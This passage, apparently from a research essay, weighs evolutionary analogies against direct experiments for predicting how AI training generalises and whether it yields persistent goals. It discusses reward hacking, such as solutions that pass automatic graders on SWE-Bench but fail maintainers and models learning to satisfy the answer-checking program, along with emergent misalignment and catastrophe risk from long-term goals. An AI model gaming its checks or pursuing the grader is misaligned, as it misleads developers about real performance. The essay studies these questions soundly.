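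Designers can include only the problems they think of and can score, and the scoring can be wrong. Reed reports that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a programming test. A forager can't satisfy its hunger with something that only looks like food, but training favours any trick that raises the score, and that trick may be the kind of narrow rule that developers were trying to avoid.

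### The case for the analogy

The best argument for using evolutionary evidence is that selection and training may solve the same mathematical problem. *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (Frank, 2026) treats natural selection as a learning algorithm. Connections between genes correspond to a network's adjustable weights, the environments a lineage has met correspond to training data, and new environments correspond to the test. For example, an animal might recognise the exact outline of one kind of snake or recognise snakes in general, and the first method fails when a different kind appears.

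Frank draws on a finding from machine learning called double descent. As a network grows, its errors on new data first fall, then rise until it is just big enough to fit the training data exactly. If it grows well beyond that size, the errors often fall again. One of the reasons Frank gives is that a very large network can fit the data in many ways, and training tends to find the simple ones. He therefore predicts that yeast should generalise better than bacteria, and multicellular organisms better still.

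These predictions are untested, and Frank's article contains no new data. They also concern a different kind of generalisation from the one Gibson and colleagues studied. Double descent is about new examples of a familiar problem, whereas the networks in that study had to handle new random processes. A larger network may simply memorise more of the processes it was trained on.

Another part of Frank's argument has more support. He says that if past environments varied mostly in one way, selection will prepare organisms for that kind of variation and leave them vulnerable to others. Letey and colleagues found the same pattern in transformers. The analogy between evolution and AI training is most convincing here. It has also led to experiments that could have contradicted it, such as those on reliable cues and lifespan.

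### The case for direct experiments

When an experiment on AI contradicts the evolutionary analogy, the experiment should usually take precedence. Karpathy is reluctant to draw lessons from animals because developers train models to imitate human documents and do not run anything like evolution. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* defends its comparison but ends by recommending direct study of trained systems. One of its reasons is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many other situations. The biology of specialists and generalists gives little reason to expect this effect.

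Ngo had considered elephants, chimpanzees and human prehistory, but he changed his mind because of the performance of one language model.

Experiments are also limited, because they only cover systems that researchers have already built. Predicting the effect of training on ten times as many environments requires extrapolating from those results, which takes some theory. Biology can suggest what to vary, such as the reliability of cues, but I would not use it to estimate how many environments a language model needs.

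### Flexible means and persistent goals

Even a reliable forecast of how flexible a system will be would not show what it will use that flexibility for. A system has flexible means if it can reach an outcome in different ways to suit the situation, and a persistent goal if it keeps pursuing the same outcome across situations. A route planner can find a route to any address but has no destination of its own. The mayfly is nearly the opposite, since it heads for polarised light in any setting and has no other way to find water.

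Which of these selection will favour depends on what varies. If an animal always needs water but the water's location changes, it benefits from a constant thirst and many ways of searching. If what is valuable changes, as the right fruit did for Mery and Kawecki's flies, a fixed preference is a handicap. The same should apply to training. Rewarding an agent for reaching the same outcome in hundreds of different worlds should encourage it to keep pursuing that outcome. Giving a language model a different instruction each time should encourage it to adopt whatever goal the instruction contains. But even then something may stay constant, such as the need to satisfy the program that checks the answers, and the model might learn to pursue that instead.

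Human evolution is the usual example of goals diverging from what was selected for. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people happily use contraception. They conclude that training will not reliably give AI systems the goals that developers intend. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* objects that neither selection nor training instils its scoring rule as a goal. Dogs evolved behaviour that worked in human homes, not a desire to spread their genes, and many breeds are friendly as a result. *the evolution argument sucks* adds that a stronger direct drive to reproduce might have left fewer humans alive today, because other things people care about helped more of their children survive.

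These objections weaken the claim that a gap between the scoring rule and the resulting goals must be disastrous, but they don't show that the goals will be good. They also suggest that flexibility can grow without any single goal growing stronger, since people became far better at getting what they want while wanting many different things.

In his discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo distinguished rewarding agents for bounded tasks from rewarding them for long-term goals in rich environments, and his concern about catastrophe was mostly about long-term goals. This distinction suggests that a developer could train an AI on many kinds of short tasks without ever rewarding it for pursuing one outcome for months. Ngo expected that an AI trained only to answer questions would find it hard to act in the world, much as chimpanzees find it hard to do science. Yudkowsky thought this offered little protection,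 because a system that produces good plans becomes an agent as soon as someone connects its output to a machine that carries them out.

Yudkowsky's point shows that a system with flexible means can be dangerous without a persistent goal of its own, since a person can supply one, but not that the system would develop one itself. An experiment could test whether broad training produces persistent goals by varying breadth and goals separately. Some agents would train in few worlds and others in many. Within each group, half would always pursue the same outcome and half would get a new one each time. The researchers would then put all the agents in an unfamiliar world with no instructions. If breadth alone produces persistent goals, the agents trained in many worlds should pursue some outcome there, even those whose training goal kept changing.
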